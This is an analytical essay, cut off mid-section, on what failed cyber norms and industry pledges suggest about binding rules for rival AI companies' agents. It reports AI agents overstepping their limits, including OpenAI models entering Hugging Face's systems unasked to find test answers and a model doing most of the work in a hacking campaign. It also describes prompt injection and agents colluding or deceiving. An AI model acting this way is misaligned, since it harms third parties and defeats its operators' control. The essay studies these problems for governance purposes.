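# What failed cyber norms predict about binding rules for rival AI companies' agents

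## What a cyber norm is and why AI companies' agents raise the same question

A cyber norm is a shared expectation about how states, companies or individuals should behave on computer networks. Governments have argued over these norms since the late 1990s, when Russia proposed a treaty against "information weapons". Western states rejected it because they doubted it would work and feared it would become an excuse to limit political speech. Voluntary norms became the usual substitute. Diplomats negotiated some at the United Nations and technology companies published their own, but most did little to restrain behavior.

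In 2026 AI companies faced a version of the same problem. Software agents they had built got into other companies' systems, and the companies began to make promises that look much like those states had made to each other. If the two situations are similar enough, people drafting rules for these agents can learn from about twenty years of earlier attempts.

### Norms and binding rules

The standard account of cyber norms comes from a political scientist and an international lawyer, Finnemore and Hollis, in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016). They use a definition by the political scientist Peter Katzenstein, for whom norms are "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity", and they find four ingredients in it:

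- Identity is the group that the norm addresses, such as states, banks or software developers. Members have to see themselves as belonging to it.
- Behaviour is what members must do or avoid. It can be as exact as an instruction to write web pages in Unicode characters, or as loose as the US Federal Trade Commission's demand for "reasonable" security from companies that hold other people's data.
- Propriety is the ground on which members call conduct right or wrong. Law is one such ground; political agreements, professional training and culture are others.
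- Collective expectation means that the members really do share the belief.

People who try to make rules tend to overlook the last ingredient. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, points out that American condemnation of hacking for commercial gain did not create a norm against it. One began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 members agreed to oppose it too. She also distinguishes norms from principles such as "information ought to be free", which don't specify who has to do what.

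Members can also profess a norm and ignore it. Finnemore and Hollis call this insincere conformity, and in 2016 experts disagreed about whether China's promise on commercial espionage was an example. Finnemore and Hollis do not dismiss such promises. The Soviet Union did not mean what it signed about human rights in the Helsinki Accords of 1975, but campaigners could still hold it to the text. That took years, which is a long time to wait for AI companies' agents to behave better.

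Norms, pledges, contracts, statutes and treaties overlap, and a document's title is a poor guide to its force. A better guide is who penalizes those who break the rule. Only the group enforces a norm, through disapproval, which has little effect on members that don't care about their standing. A pledge is a public promise, and the party that made it can abandon it and face only bad press unless a law or contract makes it binding. If one side breaks a contract, the other can sue. Prosecutors, regulators and courts enforce statutes.

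Treaties are law, but only other governments can impose consequences for a breach, and they may prefer to let it pass. In that respect, many treaties are closer to pledges than to statutes. Finnemore gives the example of Saudi Arabia, a party to the convention against discrimination against women, and notes that states attach reservations to treaties to avoid accountability.

A binding rule is one whose breach brings a penalty that the rule-breaker cannot simply refuse. A court, a regulator or the other party to a contract can impose that penalty. So can a gatekeeper, such as a browser maker, that controls access others need and can withdraw it from rule-breakers. Binding rules and norms can work together. Legislators often pass a law hoping to create a norm, and campaigners for a norm often want it in a treaty. But a law can exist without the norm, as copyright owners learned from file sharing.

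### Agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on computers with little human direction. There is no generally agreed definition, as Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but most definitions cover planning, deciding and acting over several steps. In the usual loop, described in *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a language model drafts a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, uses it, evaluates the outcome and chooses the next step. It can chain dozens of steps without a person intervening. An agent whose tool is a whole computer with a browser can do whatever a person at that keyboard could do, including most of what cyber norms were meant to prevent.

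Up to three parties are behind an agent: the company that makes the model, the operator (a company or person) that runs the agent, and the user who gives it a task. A laboratory that tests its own model on its own machines is all three. When a shopper uses an assistant that a retailer runs on a model licensed from somebody else, the three are separate, and each knows something different. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users are in the opposite position. The paper adds a recipient, who bears the effects of an agent's act without having had any part in it.

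Drafters can confuse two meanings of "deployer." According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. Reed and colleagues call the Act's deployer a "user" and reserve "deployer" for an intermediate firm that adapts the model. A clause that uses the word without defining it may bind the wrong company.

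A US lawsuit shows why this matters. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and won a preliminary injunction. The appeal depended on how the assistant connects to Amazon, which the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. On 4 August 2026 the appeals court held that the customer, with the agent's help, had "accessed" Amazon's computers and that Perplexity had not, and lifted the injunction. The court left that ruling in place in September,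 according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case is still at an early stage, and the judges said the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts the site directly. Even so, a rule that only forbids a company to "access" a rival's systems might not cover the company that runs the agent.

### Four kinds of act against another company

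The clearest example is intrusion, which means accessing a computer system without its owner's permission. OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its models did this to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

A company's agents can also take data or model outputs against the owner's terms. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can work this way. The taker may be a paying customer who asks a very large number of questions, so nobody has to break into a system. The wrong, if there is one, is mainly a breach of the terms of service, and the court in the Perplexity case expressly left such claims open.

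An agent can also use a service while hiding that it is an agent. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity is largely about this. Amazon says Perplexity disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The customers were entitled to shop and the accounts were theirs, but if Amazon is right, the disguise kept it from treating agents differently from people.

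Finally, one company's agents can interfere with another's. Language models process text both as information and as possible instructions, so an attacker can plant a command in a web page or an email for somebody's agent to read, which is called prompt injection. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, think it highly likely that attackers will use it to trick agents into giving up valuable information. Agents can also interfere with each other without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt (2025) warns in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents with private information and competing objectives can collude, deceive one another or manipulate a shared market in ways that nobody could predict by examining each agent alone. Both works deal mainly in scenarios and laboratory results, so a drafter has less evidence here than for break-ins.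 SIPRI's researchers also found no framework that required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents behave towards each other's.

### Ordered and unasked acts

Any of these acts can be ordered or unasked. An ordered act is one that a person at the company told the agent to carry out. An unasked act is one that the agent chose as a means to some other end, as when OpenAI's models went into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a test. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which is deciding what to achieve, from solution autonomy, which is working out how to achieve it. The human user keeps the first and the agent has the second.

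A ban on deliberate attacks does not cover attacks that an agent makes without being asked, because no person decided to attack. Asking the agent for its reasons helps little, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation that may have no connection to how it reached its decision. The law already deals with human agents and machines that go wrong, based on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions somebody took. A rule for unasked acts would probably have to work the same way, as a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that one's systems are not used to harm others.

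The boundary is easy to abuse. An operator could give an agent a goal it can't reach lawfully, let it choose the method, and claim to be surprised afterwards. Csernatoni and Pawlak observe that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error to pursue goals, leaves them with no preference for one means over another. An operator who knows this can foresee that the agent may break the law, even without knowing whom it will harm.

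### How companies differ from states

Three obstacles come up again and again in the history of cyber norms.

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act on a computer network. Skilled attackers can hide their identity or make an operation look like someone else's. Finnemore and Hollis note that anyone accused can therefore claim to have been framed.

A tool or act is dual-use if it can serve both defence and attack, or both lawful business and harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an example. The company's staff submitted records of the break-in to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

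Defection is breaking an agreement for one's own gain while others keep it. Amazon accuses Perplexity of this, saying the two agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents and that Perplexity then switched the feature back on.

Companies face all three, but not from the same position as states.

| | States | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A court above them | None that can compel a state without its consent | National courts, though rivals may be in different countries |
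| Number of players | Nearly 200, dozens of them with cyber forces | Few makers of leading models, very many operators |
| Records kept | Mostly secret | Logs of agents' actions, often in the operator's hands |
| Speed | Operations over days or months | Thousands of actions in a weekend |
| Intent | Officials usually choose the target | Agents may act unasked |

Companies are easier to bind with a rule than states are, mainly because they can be taken to court. Courts help less if the statute does not fit the conduct, as Amazon found. Records may also help. IMDA lists logging among an agent's usual components, and Hugging Face used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened to it. But a log is of little use to the victim if only the operator can read it.

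The number of players looks favourable only if we count the makers of models and leave out the people who operate agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people controlled some 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly ninety each, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Some operators will also use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's knowledge, and a promise among the leading laboratories will not bind them. Speed is also a greater problem for agents than it was for cyber norms. In a hacking campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, its model Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work without human guidance and compressed months of skilled labour into a few days. A rule that depends on diplomats exchanging notes will work too slowly to deal with such a campaign.

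### The trouble with studying only failures

Listing what failed cyber norms have in common does not show why they failed, because norms that held may share the same features. Suppose that ten agreements failed and that in all ten it was hard to tell who had broken them. If attribution was just as hard in ten other agreements that held, it cannot by itself explain the failures, and nobody who looked only at failures would find that out. There are many failures that could mislead a researcher in this way. Finnemore and Hollis accept that failure may be the dominant outcome for new norms.

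They also describe norms that took hold, such as the use of TCP/IP, the set of protocols by which computers exchange data on the internet. Nobody is obliged to use TCP/IP, yet everyone online does, so a norm can last without a penalty for breaking it. But this is an easy case, because a computer that ignores the protocols cannot join the internet, so its owner gains nothing by defecting.

The norm of responsible disclosure, under which people who discover a software flaw report it so that the maker can fix it, is closer to the problem of agents. Knowledge of a flaw is highly dual-use, and a finder can sell it on the black market instead of reporting it. The parties also support disclosure for different reasons. Software companies want to protect their revenue, some researchers want the reward money while others see a social duty, and governments are concerned with national security. People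 have still widely adopted the norm, which is evidence that neither dual use nor the lack of a common motive is enough to make a rule fail.

Successes can also mislead if most are cases like TCP/IP, where nobody had much reason to cheat. The most informative comparison is between rules that faced the same obstacle but had different outcomes, because any other difference between them might explain why. Even then, it is hard to tell whether a rule against secret intrusions held, because a year without reported breaches may mean that everyone complied or that nobody caught the violators.

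## What states agreed about cyber conduct and what they then did

States have negotiated over cyber conduct at the United Nations for more than twenty years. *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* (Henriksen, 2019) traces the talks to a 1998 Russian resolution that invited governments to comment on whether they wanted international principles for computer network security. Russia kept introducing similar resolutions, and in 2002 the General Assembly asked for a Group of Governmental Experts to study the matter. Such a group can issue a report only if every member agrees. The first group met in 2004 and failed because of American opposition, according to James Lewis, a consultant to a later group, in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026).

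| Forum | Years | Members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert group | 2004–05 | 15 states | No report |
| Second expert group | 2009–10 | 15 states | Short report calling for more dialogue |
| Third expert group | 2012–13 | 15 states | Agreement that international law applies to cyber operations |
| Fourth expert group | 2014–15 | 20 states | Eleven voluntary norms |
| Fifth expert group | 2016–17 | 25 states | No report |
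| Sixth expert group | 2019–21 | 25 states | Guidance on applying the norms |
| First open-ended working group | 2019–21 | All UN members | Report supporting the norms |
| Second open-ended working group | 2021–25 | All UN members | Final report and plan for a permanent forum |
| Global Mechanism | 2026 onwards | All UN members | First full meeting in July 2026 |

By the time the second group met, cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and during the war in Georgia in 2008 had made governments more nervous about an incident escalating. After that, the experts agreed more easily, as long as they kept to general principles. In 2013 they accepted that the UN Charter applies to computer networks, but they could not settle how.

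### The eleven norms of 2015

The experts who met in 2014 and 2015 came from 20 states, including Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Israel. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) they recommended eleven voluntary, non-binding norms. States should:

- cooperate to keep networks stable and prevent harmful practices
- consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is
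- not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts
- share information and help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists
- respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression
- not damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in breach of international law
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack
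- keep supply chains secure and try to stop malicious tools from spreading
- encourage people to report software flaws responsibly
- not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks

Only the norms on territory, critical infrastructure and response teams forbid much. Most of the others describe what a sensible government would do anyway, and Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, compares the whole list to "perfunctory, self-evident truths". The experts also specified that the norms do not restrict anything that international law otherwise allows.

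The infrastructure norm has the most conditions. It covers activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public, and only if that activity also breaches the state's obligations under international law. The norm therefore forbids only what international law already forbids, and a government that disputes the law can dispute the norm as well. A hacker who breaks into a power company and then waits has damaged nothing, so the norm may not cover the intrusion. Each state also decides for itself what counts as critical infrastructure, so there is no common list. A rule that forbade AI agents only "unlawful" access would have a similar weakness, since Amazon and Perplexity are still in court over what access means.

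The norm on territory is a diplomatic version of due diligence, and two of its terms make it narrow. It covers only what a state "knowingly" allows, so a government that never looks for hackers has not clearly broken it. "Internationally wrongful" is a legal term for a state's breach of its own obligations, so a ransomware gang with no government behind it may fall outside the norm. Elsewhere in their report, the experts wrote that states "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts, which is a weak commitment. The 2021 expert group explained that a state should take reasonable steps once it learns of a wrongful act, but is not expected to monitor every network in the country.

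Much depends on whether the government wants to help. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US east coast, to stop pumping for several days. President Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the hackers, who appeared to be in Russia. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of a ransomware gang at American request, and a US official said that one of them was behind the pipeline attack. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later and the cooperation ended. With AI agents, the word "knowingly" would leave a wider gap, because an operator that never reads its agents' logs could truthfully say it knew nothing about an intrusion it had not requested.

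The attribution norm mostly advises victims to consider the context of an incident, its consequences and how hard it is to identify the attacker before they blame anyone. In their chapter on law, the experts added that showing an attack came from a state's territory may not be enough to hold that state responsible, and that accusations "should be substantiated". This caution is reasonable because attackers route operations through other people's computers. But the experts set no standard of proof and named nobody to judge the evidence, so a government that relies on secret intelligence has to either expose its sources or make an accusation that the accused can dismiss.

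### Attacks on infrastructure and the breakdown of 2017

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on states to follow the experts' report. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had broken into the networks of three regional power companies months earlier by sending staff infected email attachments. They took over the operators' controls, opened circuit breakers, wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get through. Staff restored the supply within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

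In October 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence over this attack and several others. Russia has denied involvement. If the charges are right, Russia's own diplomat agreed to the infrastructure norm in June, and Russia was attacking a power grid by December. A lawyer could still argue that the norm's wording allowed the attack, because there was fighting in eastern Ukraine and the law of war sometimes permits attacks on power supplies.

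A new expert group had the job of working out how the law applies, and could not do it. Its 25 members were still considering drafts on the last day of their final session, 23 June 2017, and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) records only that they reached no consensus. They disagreed about three additions to the legal principles of 2015, which Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) describes:

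- Self-defence would allow a state to use force against a cyber operation serious enough to count as an armed attack.
- Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as hacking back, which a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law.
- International humanitarian law governs how states fight wars, for instance by requiring them to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

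Cuba rejected the draft, and Russia and China reportedly did too. The Cuban expert objected that it would "convert cyberspace into a theater of military operations" and let powerful states punish weaker ones by claiming to be victims. China had long worried about militarization too, and Henriksen grants that this worry had some basis, since many governments had put their cyber units under military command. Markoff (2017) replied for the United States in *Explanation of Position* that states refusing to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act "with no limits or constraints". ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* reports that Cuba, Russia and the United States later published their positions, but that China had not.

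Just Security's analysis treats all three points as settled law and looks outside the law for states' motives. States that launch more operations than they suffer have an interest in denying their victims a legal right to respond. States that are poor at identifying attackers, such as Cuba, would get little use out of that right. Some governments may not have wanted the West to write the rules. Henriksen also thinks the dispute was at least as much about strategy and ideology as about law, and that the result was predictable.

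Four days after the talks failed, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The attackers had hidden it in updates to a Ukrainian tax program. It looked like ransomware, but it destroyed data whether or not the victim paid. It hit the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others, and a White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military about eight months later, but Russia denied responsibility. The breakdown of the talks cannot have caused the attack, because the attackers had put a back door into the software by April, while the experts were still negotiating. Much of the damage also fell on foreign companies that the attackers may not have meant to hit, and the infrastructure norm's ban on damage covers only intentional damage.

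Many later intrusions did no visible damage. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations in the United States. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies believed they were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, which China denied. The United States may do the same. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the US had placed code inside Russia's power grid. Devanny considers this kind of preparation a worse problem in 2025 than when states agreed to the norm. Lewis proposes a new norm against placing disruptive malware in other countries' infrastructure in peacetime, which suggests that the existing norm does not clearly forbid it.

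### The 2025 report and the permanent forum

After the failure of 2017, the UN ran two parallel sets of talks, one for selected experts and one open to every member state. Both produced reports in 2021. A second open-ended group then met until July 2025, and the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) kept the eleven norms unchanged. States discussed some new norms but agreed on none, and they drafted a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the existing norms but did not finish it. They recommended further discussion of international law and of what it means to "knowingly" allow the use of one's territory.

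Opinions of the report varied with what people had expected. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, called it a significant breakthrough for such divided governments, but complained that they had weakened important language. Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group, questioned what governments had given up to reach consensus in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025). Lewis thinks the 2015 norms are still the high point of the process. The most practical result is probably a directory, opened in May 2024, of officials whom governments can contact during an incident. UN staff test it every six months by sending a message to see who answers.

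States had already agreed in 2024 on the main arrangements for a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The 2025 report added details, such as the subjects of the forum's thematic groups and the role companies may play. The forum meets for two weeks a year. Its first full meeting took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled meetings of the two thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. One group deals with threats to critical infrastructure and the other with helping countries build the skills to protect it. Decisions require consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned in April that if governments take this to mean unanimity, the forum could get as stuck as its predecessor did.

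Companies have little say in the UN forum on cyber conduct. A single state can hold up the accreditation of a company or campaign group without giving a reason, and those that are accredited can only advise. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes complaints about such objections at the July meeting. Delegates also worried that AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and makes hacking easier for people with few resources. But they wanted to avoid duplicating other UN talks on how to govern AI, so the forum seems unlikely to produce rules for companies' agents.

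Russia pressed again in July for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that only 37 states had published a position on how international law applies to cyberspace by October 2026. Most governments have therefore not said in any detail what they think the law forbids.

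### The US-China pledge on commercial espionage

One agreement outside the UN allows a better test because it covered a single kind of act by two named governments, and security companies were already counting Chinese intrusions when it began. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets or other business information to give its own companies a commercial advantage. Both governments remained free to spy for national security. G20 leaders endorsed the same rule that November.

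In June 2016 the security company FireEye published the best-known count of what happened next. It had tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served the Chinese state. Their active intrusions fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten a month by May 2016.

FireEye dated the start of the fall to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, which makes the fall weaker evidence that the pledge worked. The company suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from the US government. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking US companies in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. The same pressure may have produced both the pledge and part of the fall.

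The count is also an imperfect measure of what the two presidents promised. An intrusion into a company's network can look the same whether the thief works for an intelligence service or for a competitor, and only theft for a competitor broke the pledge. Fewer detected intrusions could also mean that hackers had become more careful. Some hackers also kept trying. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the previous three weeks, beginning the day after the pledge.

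It is not clear how long any restraint lasted. Lewis writes that the agreement collapsed after a few months, when Chinese organizations went back to commercial espionage and the United States did not object. That is hard to reconcile with FireEye's figures, which were still low eight months after the pledge, although some theft could have resumed while the total stayed down. US officials objected later. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking American companies for commercial gain. In November a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two men with stealing from technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said this violated the pledge.

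China rejected the accusations. All of these findings come from one party to the agreement, in a year when the two countries were also fighting a trade war, and no neutral body had the authority to review them. The indictment is still better evidence than a general complaint, because prosecutors had to set out specific thefts in it.

The two governments also had not agreed on which spying the pledge ruled out. According to Lewis, both accepted that a state may spy on companies for national security, but China counted the theft of purely commercial technology as serving that purpose, because it built up the country's technological base. Chinese companies were also stealing from foreign and domestic rivals for themselves, and their government couldn't or wouldn't stop them. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on its purpose, so each government could follow its own interpretation and accuse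 the other of bad faith.

At best, the pledge helped keep intrusions low for a year or two after other pressures had brought them down. The figures are consistent with that, but also with the pledge having had no effect.

### Why the norms restrained so little

Devanny mostly blames the lack of enforcement. A government that breaks a UN norm risks some embarrassment if others name it publicly, but this doesn't seem to bother the governments they name. Russia has sheltered cyber criminals without much harm to its global reputation. Lewis agrees that accountability is the main problem. He thinks an international inspectorate for cyber operations would be technically difficult and that governments would not accept one. The UN's draft checklist is so undemanding that it counts acknowledging receipt of a message as a step.

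But some agreements work without penalties. Lewis's example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which governments promise to limit exports of missile technology. It is not binding, yet he knows of very few breaches. The members all regarded the spread of missiles as dangerous, and their intelligence services shared what they saw. Cyber norms lacked both penalties and a shared view of the danger, so it is hard to say which absence mattered more.

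A rival explanation is that the great powers never intended to give up anything they valued. UN negotiators routinely kept espionage off the agenda and discussed offensive operations only in general terms, which made agreement possible but left out the worst problems. In the early years the United States thought it was ahead and did not want binding rules to limit its operations or future weapons, according to *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*. Russia and China wanted a treaty largely because it would limit the United States, and Russia also wanted control over information within its borders. SIPRI found in 2019 that two decades of talks had produced little common ground even on what the threat was.

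Parts of a government may also disagree with each other. Devanny notes that while diplomats work on the text, military and intelligence agencies protect their own freedom to operate or ignore the diplomats. The same could happen at an AI company if its policy staff sign a pledge that its engineers never build into the agents.

The history of cybercrime talks supports this explanation. UN members have agreed on a binding convention against cybercrime, which Russia also proposed, despite the same rivalries and trouble with attribution. The convention mainly targets criminals, whereas the norms apply to governments' own operations. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning predicted in 2001 that states would find rules against criminals easier to agree on. Signing a convention does not prove that conduct has improved, though, and Devanny does not expect this one to reduce cyber threats much.

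Legal disagreement explains less, though it gives governments excuses, especially under an infrastructure norm that depends on international law. The law was not the reason hackers attacked Ukraine's power companies, and the US-China pledge ran into trouble even though it didn't depend on the questions that divided the experts in 2017. If Just Security and Henriksen are right that states used those questions partly to hide strategic interests, clearer law would have made the interests harder to hide but would not have changed them.

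### The defence of the norms

Defenders of the norms can fairly reply that critics want results too soon. Finnemore wrote in 2011 that using norms is more like managing a chronic illness than curing one. International law often grows out of practice, as governments act, object to what others do and explain why. There are signs of this. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When the European Union blamed Russia that May, it invoked the expectations of responsible behaviour that all UN members, including Russia, had set. Before 2015 it would have had fewer agreed expectations to cite. Lewis, for all his criticism, also thinks that norms create a framework for long-term stability.

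Another defence of norms is that the public record makes them look weaker than they are. Outsiders find out about many of the attacks that go ahead, but if a general considers attacking a hospital and decides against it, they never find out. This may well be true, but when no attack happens, outsiders still can't tell whether a norm prevented it or the general was never tempted.

The rarity of the worst attacks is better evidence. Henriksen observed that by November 2018 no cyberattack was known to have killed or injured anyone, despite years of warnings about a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Publicly confirmed cyberattacks that cut off electricity are still few, and the best-documented ones were all in Ukraine. The norm protecting emergency response teams may also have held. Devanny lists it among the prohibitions that can seem "routinely flouted", but his examples concern only criminals' use of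 territory and infrastructure.

Norms are only one possible reason for this restraint. Attacks on power grids take months of work and may fail, spies usually want a network to keep running, and governments fear retaliation. A response team is a poor target for most attackers, so they lose almost nothing by leaving it alone, much as they lose almost nothing by following the internet's protocols.

The evidence shows that agreeing to the norms did not reliably stop a state from attacking infrastructure when it had a strong reason to. It cannot show whether there would have been more attacks without the norms. The General Assembly commended them to every state at once, so there is no comparable group of states without them, and nobody has a reliable count of attacks before and after. All eleven norms are voluntary, so comparing them with each other cannot show what enforcement would have added.

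The US-China pledge comes closer to testing that, since sanctions were a real possibility when Xi agreed to it. Intrusions fell while the pressure was growing, which suggests that the threat of sanctions did more to reduce them than the promise did. But this is a single case, and China was reorganizing its military at the same time, which may also explain the fall.

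## What technology companies promised and which industry rules held

Technology companies have also written rules for conduct on computer networks. Only some of these rules carried penalties, so comparing them with the rest gives some idea of what a penalty adds.

### Three pledges from 2018

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in which states would give up cyberattacks on private companies. He also wanted technology companies to refuse to help any government attack anyone. The convention never came about, but in April 2018 thirty-four firms, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and Oracle, announced the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a version of the pledge Smith wanted from companies.

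The signatories promised to protect all their customers, to oppose attacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises", to help users defend themselves, and to work together. They ruled out only one specific kind of conduct, saying they "will not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises", and nobody defined "innocent". Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez, in a chapter of *Governing Cyberspace* (Broeders and van den Berg, 2020), point out that this wording leaves a company free to help one state attack another, which Smith's first proposal would have ruled out.

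The line also does not cover an attack that a company makes on its own behalf. The group's August 2026 *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures* partly fills that gap by rejecting "hack back", or retaliation against an attacker outside the victim's own systems. But the group's website explains "no offense" as a commitment to "not knowingly undermining" online security, and the word "knowingly" weakens this promise as it weakened the UN norm on territory.

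By July 2019 the Accord had 110 members. More than half were American, none came from China, Russia or Israel, and Google had not joined. The members had different ideas about what they had joined. Forty of them published statements, which Gorwa and Peez collected. Some described the Accord as a campaign against cybercrime, and one firm compared it to NATO's promise of collective defence. It is doubtful that the members shared a norm, in the sense of a collective expectation.

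The signatories promised to report publicly on their progress, but they set up no public procedure for complaints or outside review, and nobody checks whether they comply. By contrast, technology companies that belong to the Global Network Initiative, a group concerned with censorship and privacy that Microsoft helped found in 2008, undergo an independent assessment every two years.

The Tech Accord's June 2026 report lists 150 signatories and describes a year of policy statements, consultation responses and conference panels, but it does not assess whether any member kept its promises. It does address governments' compliance, citing a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that governments had changed their behaviour after signing a code of practice on commercial hacking tools. The Accord is not known to have disciplined a member, though a company that helped a government with an attack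 would keep that secret.

Gorwa and Peez trace Microsoft's interest in norms to 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that it had been the first company in PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained users' data. Microsoft needed to win back trust, and it had a commercial reason to bring competitors up to whatever standard it adopted. Smaller members could present themselves as its peers. Publicity can't be the whole explanation, though, since Facebook, Cisco and Dell issued no statement about joining. A promise made for selfish reasons can still be worth something, but members lose nothing by breaking this one, which is the larger problem.

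President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018 after close planning with Microsoft. It has a wider membership and even looser terms. Two of its nine principles, which the Atlantic Council reproduces, concern how companies treat each other. Supporters should prevent the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, and they should "take steps" to stop private firms from hacking back. The United States, Russia and China declined to endorse the call at its launch, but the United States joined in 2021, as did the European Union.

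The Call's supporters include Google, Microsoft and Facebook, as well as the Chinese company Huawei and the Russian security firm Kaspersky, although neither China nor Russia signed. They also include hospitals, law firms, two Romanian communes and a recording studio. It is hard to see what conduct such a varied group could expect of one another, or which of them would notice a breach. In 2021 the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* still recommended that the working groups adopt concrete goals. It put the number of supporting states at 79. In 2026 the Paris Peace Forum, where Macron launched the Call, lists 80 states and more than 700 companies. In July 2026 the Forum announced a newer project, which pools evidence about AI-driven cyber threats.

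Siemens and eight partners launched a Charter of Trust in February 2018, and within about a year the group had 16 members, including IBM, Airbus and Allianz. The charter's ten principles, such as "user-centricity" and "security by default", are as general as anything in the Tech Accord. But the members also agreed on 17 baseline requirements for their suppliers. In February 2019, Siemens began writing these requirements into a binding clause in all new supplier contracts, starting with suppliers of security-critical parts such as software and processors.

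That clause is a binding rule in the sense used here, because a supplier that ignores it can lose a customer. Siemens later reported that many suppliers had committed to the requirements, but this is weaker evidence than a count of those that met them. The clause also binds only the supplier, which has no similar hold over Siemens. Two competing AI laboratories may have no supply contract in which to put such a clause.

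Companies are still founding groups of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud and others formed the Trusted Tech Alliance around shared operating principles (Verdict, 2026).

### Why crawlers obeyed robots.txt and then stopped

A much older rule governs crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. A site's owner can place a text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. The file names a crawler, or uses an asterisk to mean all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site it should not fetch. A crawler that follows the rule reads this file before fetching anything else. For instance, an owner can ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site by writing a line that names it, followed by a line disallowing "/".

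A robots.txt file cannot block crawlers. If a crawler requests a forbidden page, the server will normally send it. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the system in 1994, and it worked for almost three decades before the internet's standards body published it as a formal specification in 2022. The specification states that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

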